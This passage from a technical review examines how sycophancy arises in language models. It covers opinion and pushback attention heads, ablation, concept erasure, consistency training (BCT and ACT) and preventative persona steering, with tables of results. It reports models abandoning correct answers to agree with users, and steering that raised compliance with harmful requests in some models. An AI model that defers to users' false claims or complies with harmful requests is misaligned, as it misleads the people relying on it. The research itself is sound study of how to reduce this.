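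Ablation also restored the correct answer. Weakening the wrong answer at layer 25 had mostly failed to do this in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments. This is good evidence that intervening before retrieval works better than repairing the result afterwards.

The side effects are less certain. The team measured plain accuracy only on questions that the model got right under every rearrangement of the options, and accuracy might fall more on questions it answers less consistently. Testing specificity would also require a condition with a correct user, which the study lacks, since the user is wrong in every deceptive run. Opinion heads presumably carry the user's answer whether it is right or wrong, so the ablated model may be less able to use a correct suggestion.

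Removing heads one at a time can also miss backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT‑2 small, an older model in which three known heads do most of the name copying. Eight backup heads look unimportant until those three are removed. Scoring each head by the effect of removing it alone identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.60, not far above guessing. Scoring each head by how much its importance grew after the main three were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that at least some of this apparent self-repair reflects heads that were already counteracting each other in the intact model.

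Sycophancy fell in the cumulative test, so any backups for Llama's opinion heads did not fully compensate. Larger models may be harder to treat this way. The heads that Pandey studied, which seem to detect false claims, were necessary as a set in Mistral 7B but not in Llama models with 70 billion parameters, probably because other components could perform the same function. Estimates of how concentrated sycophancy is also depend on the method. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the ten most important heads together accounted for only 1.6 to 4.4% of the causal effect of whole layers.

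### What the opinion heads carry

To test whether the heads were only copying the letter "B", Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama with four other kinds of prompt and compared the ten strongest early heads with the original ten.

| Form of pressure | Correlation with original effects | Heads in both top tens |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a question without options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion given after the model's first answer | 0.73 | 8 |
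| Opinion that describes the answer | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

In the third row, the user might favour "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" without mentioning hydrogen or (B). The team made sure that these descriptions shared no content words with the answer. They also found that none of the ten opinion heads were induction heads, a common kind that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it.

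These comparisons show that mostly the same heads matter across three ways of naming an answer. But the paper reports ablations only for the original format, so it is unclear how much removing the heads would reduce sycophancy in the others.

The researchers also tested whether an opinion head carries the answer itself or a reference to it. They took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. If the head carried "hydrogen", the model should have become more likely to say "hydrogen" there. Outputs from answer-retrieval heads had this effect, but the effect was only about a fifth as large for opinion heads. The team concluded that opinion heads mainly carry a reference that later heads have to resolve in the original prompt. The opinion heads might instead carry a partial description of hydrogen that later heads use to search the prompt. This would also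 explain the weaker effect, since the search would fail on an unrelated question.

Much of this mechanism exists before assistant training. Llama's base and assistant versions share seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. The assistant version's top ten opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base version. The retrieval heads hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that later training amplifies the opinion heads.

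Comparing only the heads that are strongest in one version exaggerates the difference. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the assistant version. Each effect is measured as a fraction of the total shift in that model, so the increase shows that these heads account for more of the opinion's influence, but not that the influence itself grew. Undoing assistant training would still leave a working version of the route.

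### "Are you sure?" takes another route

The last row of the table covers content-free pushback, in which the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model changes a correct answer even though no one has proposed another. Restoring the earlier output of some heads helped bring back the model's first answer, but the same heads had the opposite effect when the user named an answer. Probes could read the correct answer from several of these heads, and Chen and colleagues infer that the heads use this information to suppress the correct answer.

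They found a largely separate set of heads in Mistral as well. Gemma gave way to this kind of pushback on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 usable examples, too few to analyse.

It is reasonable to infer suppression, but these heads may be suppressing the model's previous answer, whatever it was, rather than the correct answer, since the two were the same in every example. If so, the heads would make a model more likely to abandon wrong answers as well as correct ones, and ablating them would make it less likely to abandon either. Chen and colleagues could have distinguished these possibilities by challenging wrong answers too.

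Removing the opinion heads should therefore make a model less likely to accept "(B)" because the user said so, but leave much of its tendency to retreat when someone merely expresses doubt. This is a prediction from the small overlap between the opinion heads and the pushback heads. Four of the top ten are the same, so the tendency to retreat may also weaken somewhat. The paper doesn't measure how the model responds to pushback after ablating the opinion heads, or ablate the pushback heads to see whether stated opinions still sway the model.

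### When doubt improves an answer

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged both right and wrong answers using the same pushback wording as Chen and colleagues. The effect depended on how much the model could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3‑4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers on MMLU and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

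If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, the challenge changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3‑4B began at 66.0% accuracy, so with long replies the change is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. A model that ignored the challenge would gain nothing. A model that is usually right may not gain either, because it has more correct answers that it could change. OLMo 2 7B started at 76.6% on a set of science questions and fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

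Lee also tried to stop Qwen3‑4B from caving in by adding a steering vector at layer 18. When final answers were read before the model could reason, the vector lowered the rate of abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it cut corrections of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. One would expect both drops if the model had a single tendency to drop its previous answer and the vector suppressed that tendency.

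A model's tendencies to correct wrong answers and to abandon right ones seem less closely linked when it has more room to reason. Lee trained a probe to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used the probe to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe improved on a prediction based on the model's confidence alone when replies were cut short, but added nothing when replies were long. Chen and colleagues made their models answer immediately with a letter, so their findings about pushback heads may apply better to models without room to think than to models in normal conversation.

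Steering individual heads may be more selective even in short exchanges. Genadi and colleagues focused on how often models abandoned correct answers, but their accuracy figures also imply how often models corrected wrong ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering the selected heads halved the share of correct answers abandoned, while the share of wrong answers corrected fell only from about 25% to 22%. In Gemma 3 4B, the share corrected rose from about 24% to 39%. These implied rates are approximate, because an AI grader marked the answers and the steering also changed some of the first answers, but they suggest that Lee's trade-off is not inevitable.

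### Erasing the opinion

Ablating the opinion heads disrupts one route by which the user's opinion reaches the last token, but the opinion remains in the user's message. The model turns the letter in "I believe the answer is (B)" into a vector before any attention head operates, so a probe at that token or any remaining head can still read it.

Concept erasure tries to remove a chosen piece of information, such as the option the user favours, from a model's activations. *LEACE* (2023) presents least-squares concept erasure, which guarantees that no linear probe can then predict that information from the activations with a lower expected loss than a probe that gives the same prediction every time. This holds for cross-entropy and any other convex loss.

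No linear probe can predict the user's opinion better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every opinion. A linear probe's average output for a group depends only on that group's average activation, so if users who favour (B) and users who favour (D) have the same average activation, the probe's average output is the same for both. Variation around that average cannot reduce the expected error, because the measure of error is convex.

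The method reaches this condition with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The formula first subtracts μ, the average of all the activations. W then rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated between directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation. Among transformations of this form that achieve the guarantee, it makes the smallest average squared change. With four possible opinions, it removes at most three directions out of thousands, because the averages of four groups can differ from the overall average in at most three independent directions.

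A steering vector can't satisfy this condition, since adding a constant moves every group's average by the same amount.

The guarantee covers only linear readers. Suppose that, along one direction, half the users who favour (B) produce an activation of 1 and half produce −1, while all those who favour (D) produce 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. A reader that squares the activation can separate the groups perfectly, and a language model's later layers are not linear. The condition also has to hold for the prompts the model actually receives. If the averages came from users who name a letter, the formula might not neutralise the activations produced by a user who describes hydrogen instead.

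Erasing the opinion at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can compute it again from related information that remains. *LEACE* therefore describes "concept scrubbing", which applies erasure at every layer in turn. The paper tested this on grammatical categories, not users' opinions.

Completely removing the user's opinion would also make the model a poor assistant, because it could no longer explain a user's mistake or use evidence the user supplied.

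Erasure would not remove the causal basis of sycophancy either. The opinion heads and retrieval heads that make the model defer to the user would still be in the weights, even though the model would have no readable record of the user's opinion for them to pass on. If someone switched the erasure off, or a new kind of prompt got past it, those heads could work as before.

### Decodable does not mean disposed

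Researchers more often make the reverse inference. They intervene, find that a probe can still detect the user's opinion, and conclude that the model is still disposed to sycophancy. That follows only if some component still turns the opinion into an answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separately measured which features a probe detects and which drive the model's behaviour. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely about factual statements and used an existing probe that separates true statements from false ones. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

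They then removed equally large sets of 16 features. The last column is the relative change in the probe's output.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features on both lists changed twice as many answers as removing those closest to the probe, but moved the probe's reading by less than a third as much. So an intervention can leave a probe's reading almost unchanged and still affect behaviour more than one that moves the reading further. The changes didn't improve the answers. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

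When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of answers changed, so the direction did affect the model's behaviour. Selecting features by both their activity and their match to the probe changed 17.6%. However, the assumption that the model relies on the features a probe weights most heavily did not hold. The evidence comes from one layer of one model and concerns truth rather than users' opinions.

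Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, give a clearer example of models encoding information that they mostly fail to use. They gave eight models written descriptions of engineering sketches and asked how pairs of elements were related, for example whether two lines were parallel. On a scale where random guessing gives about 0.13 and a perfect score is 1, linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34.

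Fine-tuning on only 400 examples substantially improved the answers of the three models that Liang and colleagues trained. A little training may therefore make a model's answers depend on information that previously had little effect on them, although the training could also have taught the models something new. The ablated Llama still represents the user's opinion at the user's tokens. This isn't evidence that the model is currently inclined to agree, but later training might create a new route by which the opinion affects its answers.

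A better test of whether the inclination survives would measure the push, Yao and colleagues' term for how far the user's message reduces the lead of the model's own answer. Chen and colleagues report how many answers changed after ablation, and that number can fall to zero while a weaker push remains. If an unsupported opinion also stopped producing a push, and the model could still say what the user believed and accept a well-founded correction, that would make a strong case that the inclination no longer operated for stated opinions.

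Setting the opinion heads' output weights to zero would at least change the model itself, which in Johnston's and Lewis's terms is closer to annealing the glass than to packing it. But it would alter only those heads. The late heads could still retrieve a wrong answer if something else directed them to it, and most of the heads that respond to "Are you sure?" would remain.

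## Training the outputs or training the activations to ignore the user's opinion

A developer can disable the opinion heads only after someone has found them, but can train the model without knowing where they are. The developer specifies what the model should do, and the training procedure adjusts whichever weights bring its behaviour closer to that.

In a 2023 test with false sums, Wei and colleagues showed how readily models follow a user's opinion. They also fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which that opinion had no bearing on the truth. In *Linear probe penalties reduce LLM sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) instead trained a linear probe on labelled examples and lowered the reward for responses that the probe scored as sycophantic. A model trained this way can earn more reward by deferring less or by deferring in ways the probe misses.

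Both approaches need labels. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) avoided this by using the model's own behaviour as the standard. If a model answers (C) when nobody states an opinion, it should also answer (C) when the user favours (B). The team trained models to do this through their outputs and, separately, through their activations. Alexander Turner had earlier helped develop the Llama 2 steering vectors.

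### Copying the answer given without an opinion

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, uses pairs of prompts. A clean prompt contains only a question, such as 2 + 2 with two options. The wrapped prompt adds an opinion: "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Before training starts, the model answers the clean prompt and the researchers save its answer, y. They then fine-tune the model to give y in response to the wrapped prompt, x. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as a sum of terms of the form

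−log π_θ(y | x),

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with its current weights θ gives the saved answer. If that probability is 10%, the term is about 2.3. At 90% it is about 0.1.

If the saved answer is wrong, the model learns to give that wrong answer whatever the user thinks. The saved answer should at least be one the model itself would have given. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT‑3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

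This loss depends only on the output. Training can reduce it by keeping the opinion out of the computation that produces the answer, but also by increasing the margin by which the model favours its own answer or by adding a second influence that offsets the opinion's.

### Copying the activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) makes a more specific demand. The model has to process the question as it would have done without the opinion.

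Irpan and colleagues first used activation patching to check whether changing the activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the clean prompt and inserted the resulting activations into a run on the wrapped prompt, and they stopped patching once the model began its reply. Without patching, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. Patching layer 20 alone raised this to 65%, and patching all layers raised it to 86%. When only one layer is patched, the opinion can still affect the answer through other layers.

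The 86% is about as high as this score could go. A model with 61% accuracy that ignored the user entirely would still pick the user's wrong option by chance on about 13% of questions, if the researchers chose that option at random from the three wrong ones. It is less clear how well the experiment represents the training method, because the main text describes patching every token of the prompt, which would have overwritten the user's opinion, while a figure caption describes patching only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

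The training method turns the patch into a target. For each token t and layer l, it measures the squared distance between two activations, then averages:

L = mean over t and l of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_θ₀(clean)‖²

Here h_θ and h_θ₀ are the residual streams under the current and original weights, respectively. The target is frozen, so training can only reduce the loss by changing how the model processes the wrapped prompt. If the target could move, training could also reduce the loss by changing how the model handles questions when nobody has stated an opinion. Irpan and colleagues multiplied the loss by 0.0001 because even small gradients from activations can change a model's behaviour a lot. Africa and Mani (2026) use the same factor in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* and note that activations can exceed 300 in magnitude.

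Training was unstable when the team tried to match every token, so they matched only the longest stretch of text shared at the end of both prompts. If the opinion comes first, this stretch contains the question and the options but not the opinion. The loss also does not cover the model's reply.

### Similar scores

The evaluation used MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided that answer, and its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions. The "Ceiling" column gives the estimated percentage of questions on which a model that ignores the suggestion would avoid the wrong answer, using the calculation above.

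| Model | Avoided, before | After BCT | After ACT | Ceiling | Accuracy, before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 87 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 92 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 89 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 94 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 97 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

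Irpan and colleagues conclude that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy equally well. That is roughly true of the Gemma models, where each method raised the score by 10 to 15 points. On Gemini, ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, while accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The researchers had expected ACT either to prove too difficult or to work much better than BCT, and they write that they were wrong.

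None of the models reached its ceiling. In the Gemma models, training closed between a third and just over half of the gap. Gemma 2 2B scored 64.0% after ACT, far below the 86% it reached with all layers patched.

Direct preference optimisation gave less consistent results. The team trained models to prefer their answer to the clean prompt over their answer to the wrapped prompt. This produced the best score of any method on Gemma 2 2B, at 72.0%, but lowered Gemini's score from 86.0% to 73.0%.

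### Different changes inside

Irpan and colleagues tested whether ACT was effectively the same method as BCT by tracking both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. Training with BCT reduced the BCT loss, but the distance between activations rose. Training with ACT kept the activations close but barely reduced the BCT loss. The team took this as evidence that the methods lead to "mechanistically different solutions".

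The distance may have risen because BCT shifted the model's activations in general, even if it nearly eliminated the opinion's effect on them. This is possible if the team measured distance with the ACT loss, which compares the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt with the original model's on the clean prompt. Suppose that, along one direction, the original model has an activation of 10 on the clean prompt and 13 on the wrapped one, and that after BCT these values are 15 and 15.5. The distance from the original model's clean activation has grown from 3 to 5.5, although the opinion's effect has fallen from 3 to 0.5. Comparing the trained model's activations on the two prompts would have separated the opinion's effect from the general shift.

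Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found a similar pattern in the losses. They also trained the same model with two related methods, one matching the activations inside the multilayer perceptrons and the other matching the attention patterns. For each method, they computed the average difference between the trained and original models' activations on 300 prompts. At layer 13, the shifts from the three activation-based methods were similar, with average cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79. The shift from BCT was almost perpendicular to them at that layer and pointed partly the opposite way at a deeper one.

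In this study, however, BCT hardly worked on Gemma 3 4B. A suggestion raised the rate of choosing the suggested answer by 52.0 percentage points before training, 52.4 after BCT and 0.1 after ACT. The team therefore seems to have compared three successful interventions with a failed one, and the different direction could reflect that failure rather than a different way of reducing sycophancy.

A more recent comparison used versions of BCT that did reduce sycophancy. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 questions, always with the user's suggestion before the question. They then measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer that the user suggested, using new questions that the model answered correctly on its own. In Gemma, this rate fell from 49.0% to 11.6% after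 BCT and 24.1% after ACT. In Llama, it fell from 55.5% to 35.0% after BCT and 23.6% after ACT.

They then copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, to see where the improvement came from. In Llama, copying layers 0 to 8 reproduced about 70% of the improvement for either method, as did copying layers 9 to 14. Copying the layers after 18 reproduced 25% for BCT but only 8% for ACT. The percentages add up to more than 100 because two blocks can each be enough to correct the same answer. By this measure, the methods work in much the same part of the model, though BCT also relies on later layers. Two changes can occur in the same layers and still push the activations in different directions, so this is consistent with the earlier results.

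Some of BCT's effect may have little to do with opinions. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the same saved answers after deleting the suggestions from the prompts. Gemma's rate fell to 23.7%, a drop about two-thirds as large as the one from BCT. This training may have increased the lead of Gemma's own answers over the alternatives, so that the same push from a suggestion changed fewer of them. Llama's rate rose slightly, to 59.2%.

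The two methods can therefore produce equal sycophancy scores through different internal changes. The loss curves and activation shifts give some reason to think this happened here, but they don't show how each method changed the internal process by which the user's opinion affects the answer.

### Does matching activations remove the route?

If ACT's loss fell to zero on every prompt, the last token of the prompt would have the same activations whether or not the user had stated an opinion, so the opinion could not affect the first token of the reply. No probe, linear or nonlinear, could detect the opinion from the activations of the shared text, which would make ACT as thorough as erasing the opinion for those tokens.

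Training the activations would still leave the user's opinion readable at the tokens that state it, which the loss doesn't cover, and later tokens of the reply could attend to it. Irpan and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why patching didn't prevent every sycophantic answer, and it applies equally to the trained models.

In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and a low average can be misleading. Suppose the user's opinion shifts the activations by the same amount at each of 100 shared tokens. If training removes the shift at every token but the last, the loss falls by 99%. But the model produces its answer at the last token, where the opinion has as much influence as before.

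Gupta and colleagues tested whether the trained models still used the same attention heads to follow a user's suggestion. In earlier work, they had identified a few "reader" heads, which attend from the answer position to the suggested letter, and "writer" heads, which carry much of the suggestion's effect on the answer. After training, they took the questions that the model still got wrong because of a suggestion or another misleading hint, and reset these heads to their values without the hint. This corrected 84% of the remaining errors in Gemma and 68% in Llama after ACT, compared with 82% and 65% in the original models. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 7% in these models.

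This is good evidence that training hadn't removed the mechanism, but weaker evidence that the user's opinion still enters by the same route, because much of the effect came from the writer heads. In Gemma after ACT, resetting only the writers corrected 75% of the errors, while resetting only the readers corrected 25%. If the writers resemble the answer-retrieval heads that Chen and colleagues found, resetting them would restore the correct answer regardless of how the opinion had entered.

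The reader heads' attention is more direct evidence. After ACT, Gemma's reader heads attended to the suggestion only 14% less on average. The drop was 20% on questions where training had corrected the answer and 2% where the model still followed the user. Most of that attention therefore remains, though reducing it may be part of how the training works. The comparison is only correlational, and how strongly a head attends to a token doesn't measure how much the token changes the answer.

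### Moving the opinion

Irpan and colleagues tested their models on new questions but used the same kind of pressure as in training: a suggested answer. Gupta and colleagues also used a suggested answer but changed its position in the prompt. In training, it had always come before the question. The table gives the percentage by which training reduced wrong answers that matched the suggestion.

| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
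|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |

BCT made Llama more likely to follow a late suggestion than it had been before training. Late suggestions are more persuasive to begin with, but that can't explain most of the difference in results between early and late suggestions. When Gupta and colleagues compared only suggestions that had been about equally persuasive, ACT still removed 82% of Llama's errors when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

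ACT may work less well when the opinion comes after the options partly because it is restricted to the shared ending. During training, the question and options always came after the opinion, so the model learned to process them as if the opinion weren't there. When the opinion comes after the options, the last tokens have to ignore it in a position where it never appeared during training. BCT has no such restriction and also worked less well, so the fixed position in the training data probably matters too. Varying the opinion's position during BCT raised Gemma's reduction in sycophancy from 18% to 93% when the opinion came at the end of the prompt. In Llama, the same change made training work when the opinion came at the end but roughly halved its effect when the opinion came first.

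Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested letter about as often with the suggestion as without it. In Llama, it was less sensitive to the suggestion's position, reducing errors by 97.3% when the suggestion came before the question and by 61.5% when it came at the end. It seemed to have a similar advantage in Gemma, but the trained model answered (D) to more than half of the questions, which makes a model look resistant to every suggestion except (D).

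The gap was larger on a different kind of question. Gautam and colleagues tested their ACT models on suggested answers and on Anthropic's questionnaire of opinion questions, the source of Panickssery's steering vector. The first two columns show how much more often the models chose the suggested answer, in percentage points. The next two show how often the models sided with the user on the questionnaire, where 50% would indicate no sycophancy.

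| Model | Suggested answer, before | After ACT | Questionnaire, before | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 0.1 | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | −0.8 | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 1.9 | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | −0.2 | 87.8% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.8 | 1.1 | 87.7% | 79.1% |

For suggested answers, these results come close to removal, at least in behaviour, but the same models still sided with the user on most matters of opinion. BCT produced the reverse pattern in Gemma 3 27B, where the effect of a suggested answer fell only from 45.1 to 41.3 points, while agreement on the questionnaire fell from 91.7% to 46.2%. A developer who used only one of these tests would have reached opposite conclusions about which method worked, depending on the test.

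ACT therefore changes part of what produces sycophancy, but only for particular forms of pressure. The model still represents the user's opinion, and the heads that respond to it mostly still do. Sycophancy returns when the opinion appears elsewhere in the prompt or concerns another kind of question.

### Users who are right

The ACT and BCT losses are both lowest when the model ignores the user's opinion entirely. Gupta and colleagues tested whether this training also makes models reject correct suggestions. They took questions that the model got wrong on its own and had the user suggest either the correct answer or another wrong one. After ACT, the rate at which Llama followed correct suggestions fell from 66% to 18%, and the rate for wrong ones fell from 57% to 15%. After BCT, Gemma's rates fell from 62% to 6% for correct suggestions and from 57% to 5% for wrong ones.

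This is a demanding test, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. It could still reasonably give some weight to users who tend to be right. Training on this data pushed the model the other way, because only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were correct, fewer than random guessing among four options would produce. In 144 of those 239 cases, Gemma's saved answer disagreed with the user, so BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion in favour of its own wrong answer.

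The researchers tried to correct this by changing the answers that BCT taught. In one version, they shifted the saved answers towards the user's suggestion, as if users were right 80% of the time. In another, they used the correct labels to fix wrong answers where the user was right, and dropped the remaining wrong ones. Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also of wrong ones. The problem may not be limited to small models. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models became less likely to agree with correct users after training with a target equivalent to BCT's.

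The approach also depends on how the model behaves when nobody has stated an opinion. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model that behaves badly on clean prompts could learn to do so more consistently. Gupta and colleagues report that Africa and Mani found consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, and that the increase was statistically significant for ACT.

Rewarding correct answers avoids treating the clean response as the ideal. *Making bias non-predictive* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with suggestions that are correct half the time, where the model is rewarded for answering correctly whether or not the suggestion is right. Gupta and colleagues report that these models kept their performance when the user was correct. Like Wei and colleagues' synthetic data, the method needs the correct answers, so it loses the main convenience of consistency training,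 which is working without them.

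## Preventing a trait during fine-tuning and finding it later in special contexts

Consistency training is meant to correct a model that already defers to users. Fine-tuning can also make a model more sycophantic, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT‑4o, so a developer may want to prevent a model from picking up the trait. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, proposed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors*. In their method, the developer pushes the model towards sycophancy during fine-tuning and stops pushing when training ends.

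### A vector for a trait

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) or "evil". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), extracting one is automatic and requires only a written description of the trait.

The steps are set out by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, who used the method for "evil". The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for good behaviour. An AI judge keeps only the questions on which both prompts worked. For each of these, the researchers average the residual stream at a chosen layer over all the tokens of the reply, and then subtract one group's average from the other's:

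v = (1/N) Σ h₊(qᵢ) − (1/N) Σ h₋(qᵢ)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the averages for question qᵢ under the two prompts. Unlike Panickssery's vector, which came from a single answer letter, a vector averaged over whole replies can pick up anything that differs between them, including praise and tone. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and agreement, so a persona vector for sycophancy may well mix the two. (The vectors for doubt that Kelkar and colleagues tested came from roles, such as Skeptic, and not from traits.)

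The vector can also measure what fine-tuning did to a model. If h̄₀ is the average activation on a set of prompts before fine-tuning and h̄₁ the average afterwards, the shift along the vector is

v·(h̄₁ − h̄₀) / ‖v‖.

Runjin Chen's team found that this shift correlated strongly with changes in how much of the trait a model showed, so a developer could use the shift as a warning. But activations can move along a direction without causing the behaviour, so the team also intervened on the vector.

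### Subtracting it afterwards or adding it during training

One intervention, ordinary steering, subtracts the vector while the fine-tuned model runs. The other, preventative steering, adds the vector throughout fine-tuning by replacing the activation h with h + αv. The developer then removes the vector, so the finished model runs without any intervention.

A later post by two of the paper's researchers, *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), compares the methods in more detail. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5‑7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards, strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, cut that accuracy to 37% and lowered the model's MMLU score. Preventative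 steering reached the same level of hallucination with 79% accuracy on the new facts, without lowering the MMLU score.

In the post's sycophancy experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on correct medical answers and, separately, on answers it had written itself. Neither dataset made it more sycophantic. When they added the sycophancy vector during this training, the model's sycophancy score fell from its modest starting level to about zero, again with little effect on MMLU. So the method lowered the model's existing score, rather than only preventing training from raising it.

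An independent audit found weaker effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, trait scores rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores after fine-tuning with the steering vector at its greatest strength. The last two columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

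| Trait and model | Trait score with vector | Harmful compliance, no vector | Harmful compliance, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

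Only Llama's sycophancy score returned to the range of the original models. The two Qwen models learned most of the sycophancy in the data despite the vector. These results probably differ from the post's in part because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Each of the audit's figures comes from a single training run.

General capability also held up in the audit, where MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength of the vector changed. However, the hallucination vector changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. The sycophancy vector changed refusals less, and its effect depended on the test. The 14B model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest, while its HarmBench score stayed the same. These changes would not show up in MMLU scores. The audit doesn't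 show whether preventative steering works better than subtraction, because the team subtracted the vector only from the original models, which had never learned the traits.

### What the weights learn

Researchers describe preventative steering in two ways, with different implications for what remains in the model. Tang and colleagues write that the steering vector removes the need for training to encode the trait in the weights. On this description, the trait is never learned, so there is nothing to suppress. Kaczér and colleagues write that the weights shift away from the trait to compensate for the vector, which sounds more like adding a counterweight.

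As a simplified example, suppose fitting the training data requires a shift of s along the sycophancy direction, and the developer supplies a shift of α in the same direction. The weights then have to supply only the remainder, s − α. If s and α are both 6, training doesn't push the weights along that direction. If α is 4, they learn a shift of 2, and the finished model is somewhat more sycophantic than before. If α is 8, they learn a shift of −2, away from sycophancy.

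When the model trains on its own answers, s is zero, and any vector leaves a shift of −α in the weights. The finished model then behaves as if someone were permanently subtracting the vector. This would explain why sycophancy fell to about zero in Chen and Arditi's experiment, even though the data did not teach the model to be less sycophantic. It would also mean that the method had stored a steering vector in the weights and left in place the components that turn an opinion into agreement.

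Training could also fit the same data by making later layers stop responding to the vector, so that moving activations in that direction no longer increased sycophancy. This would be closer to removal. Researchers could distinguish it from a counterweight by comparing the finished model with the original, both without the vector. A counterweight should shift the average activation away from sycophancy. If later layers had stopped responding to the direction, the average could stay the same, and adding the vector back would have less effect than it had on the original model.

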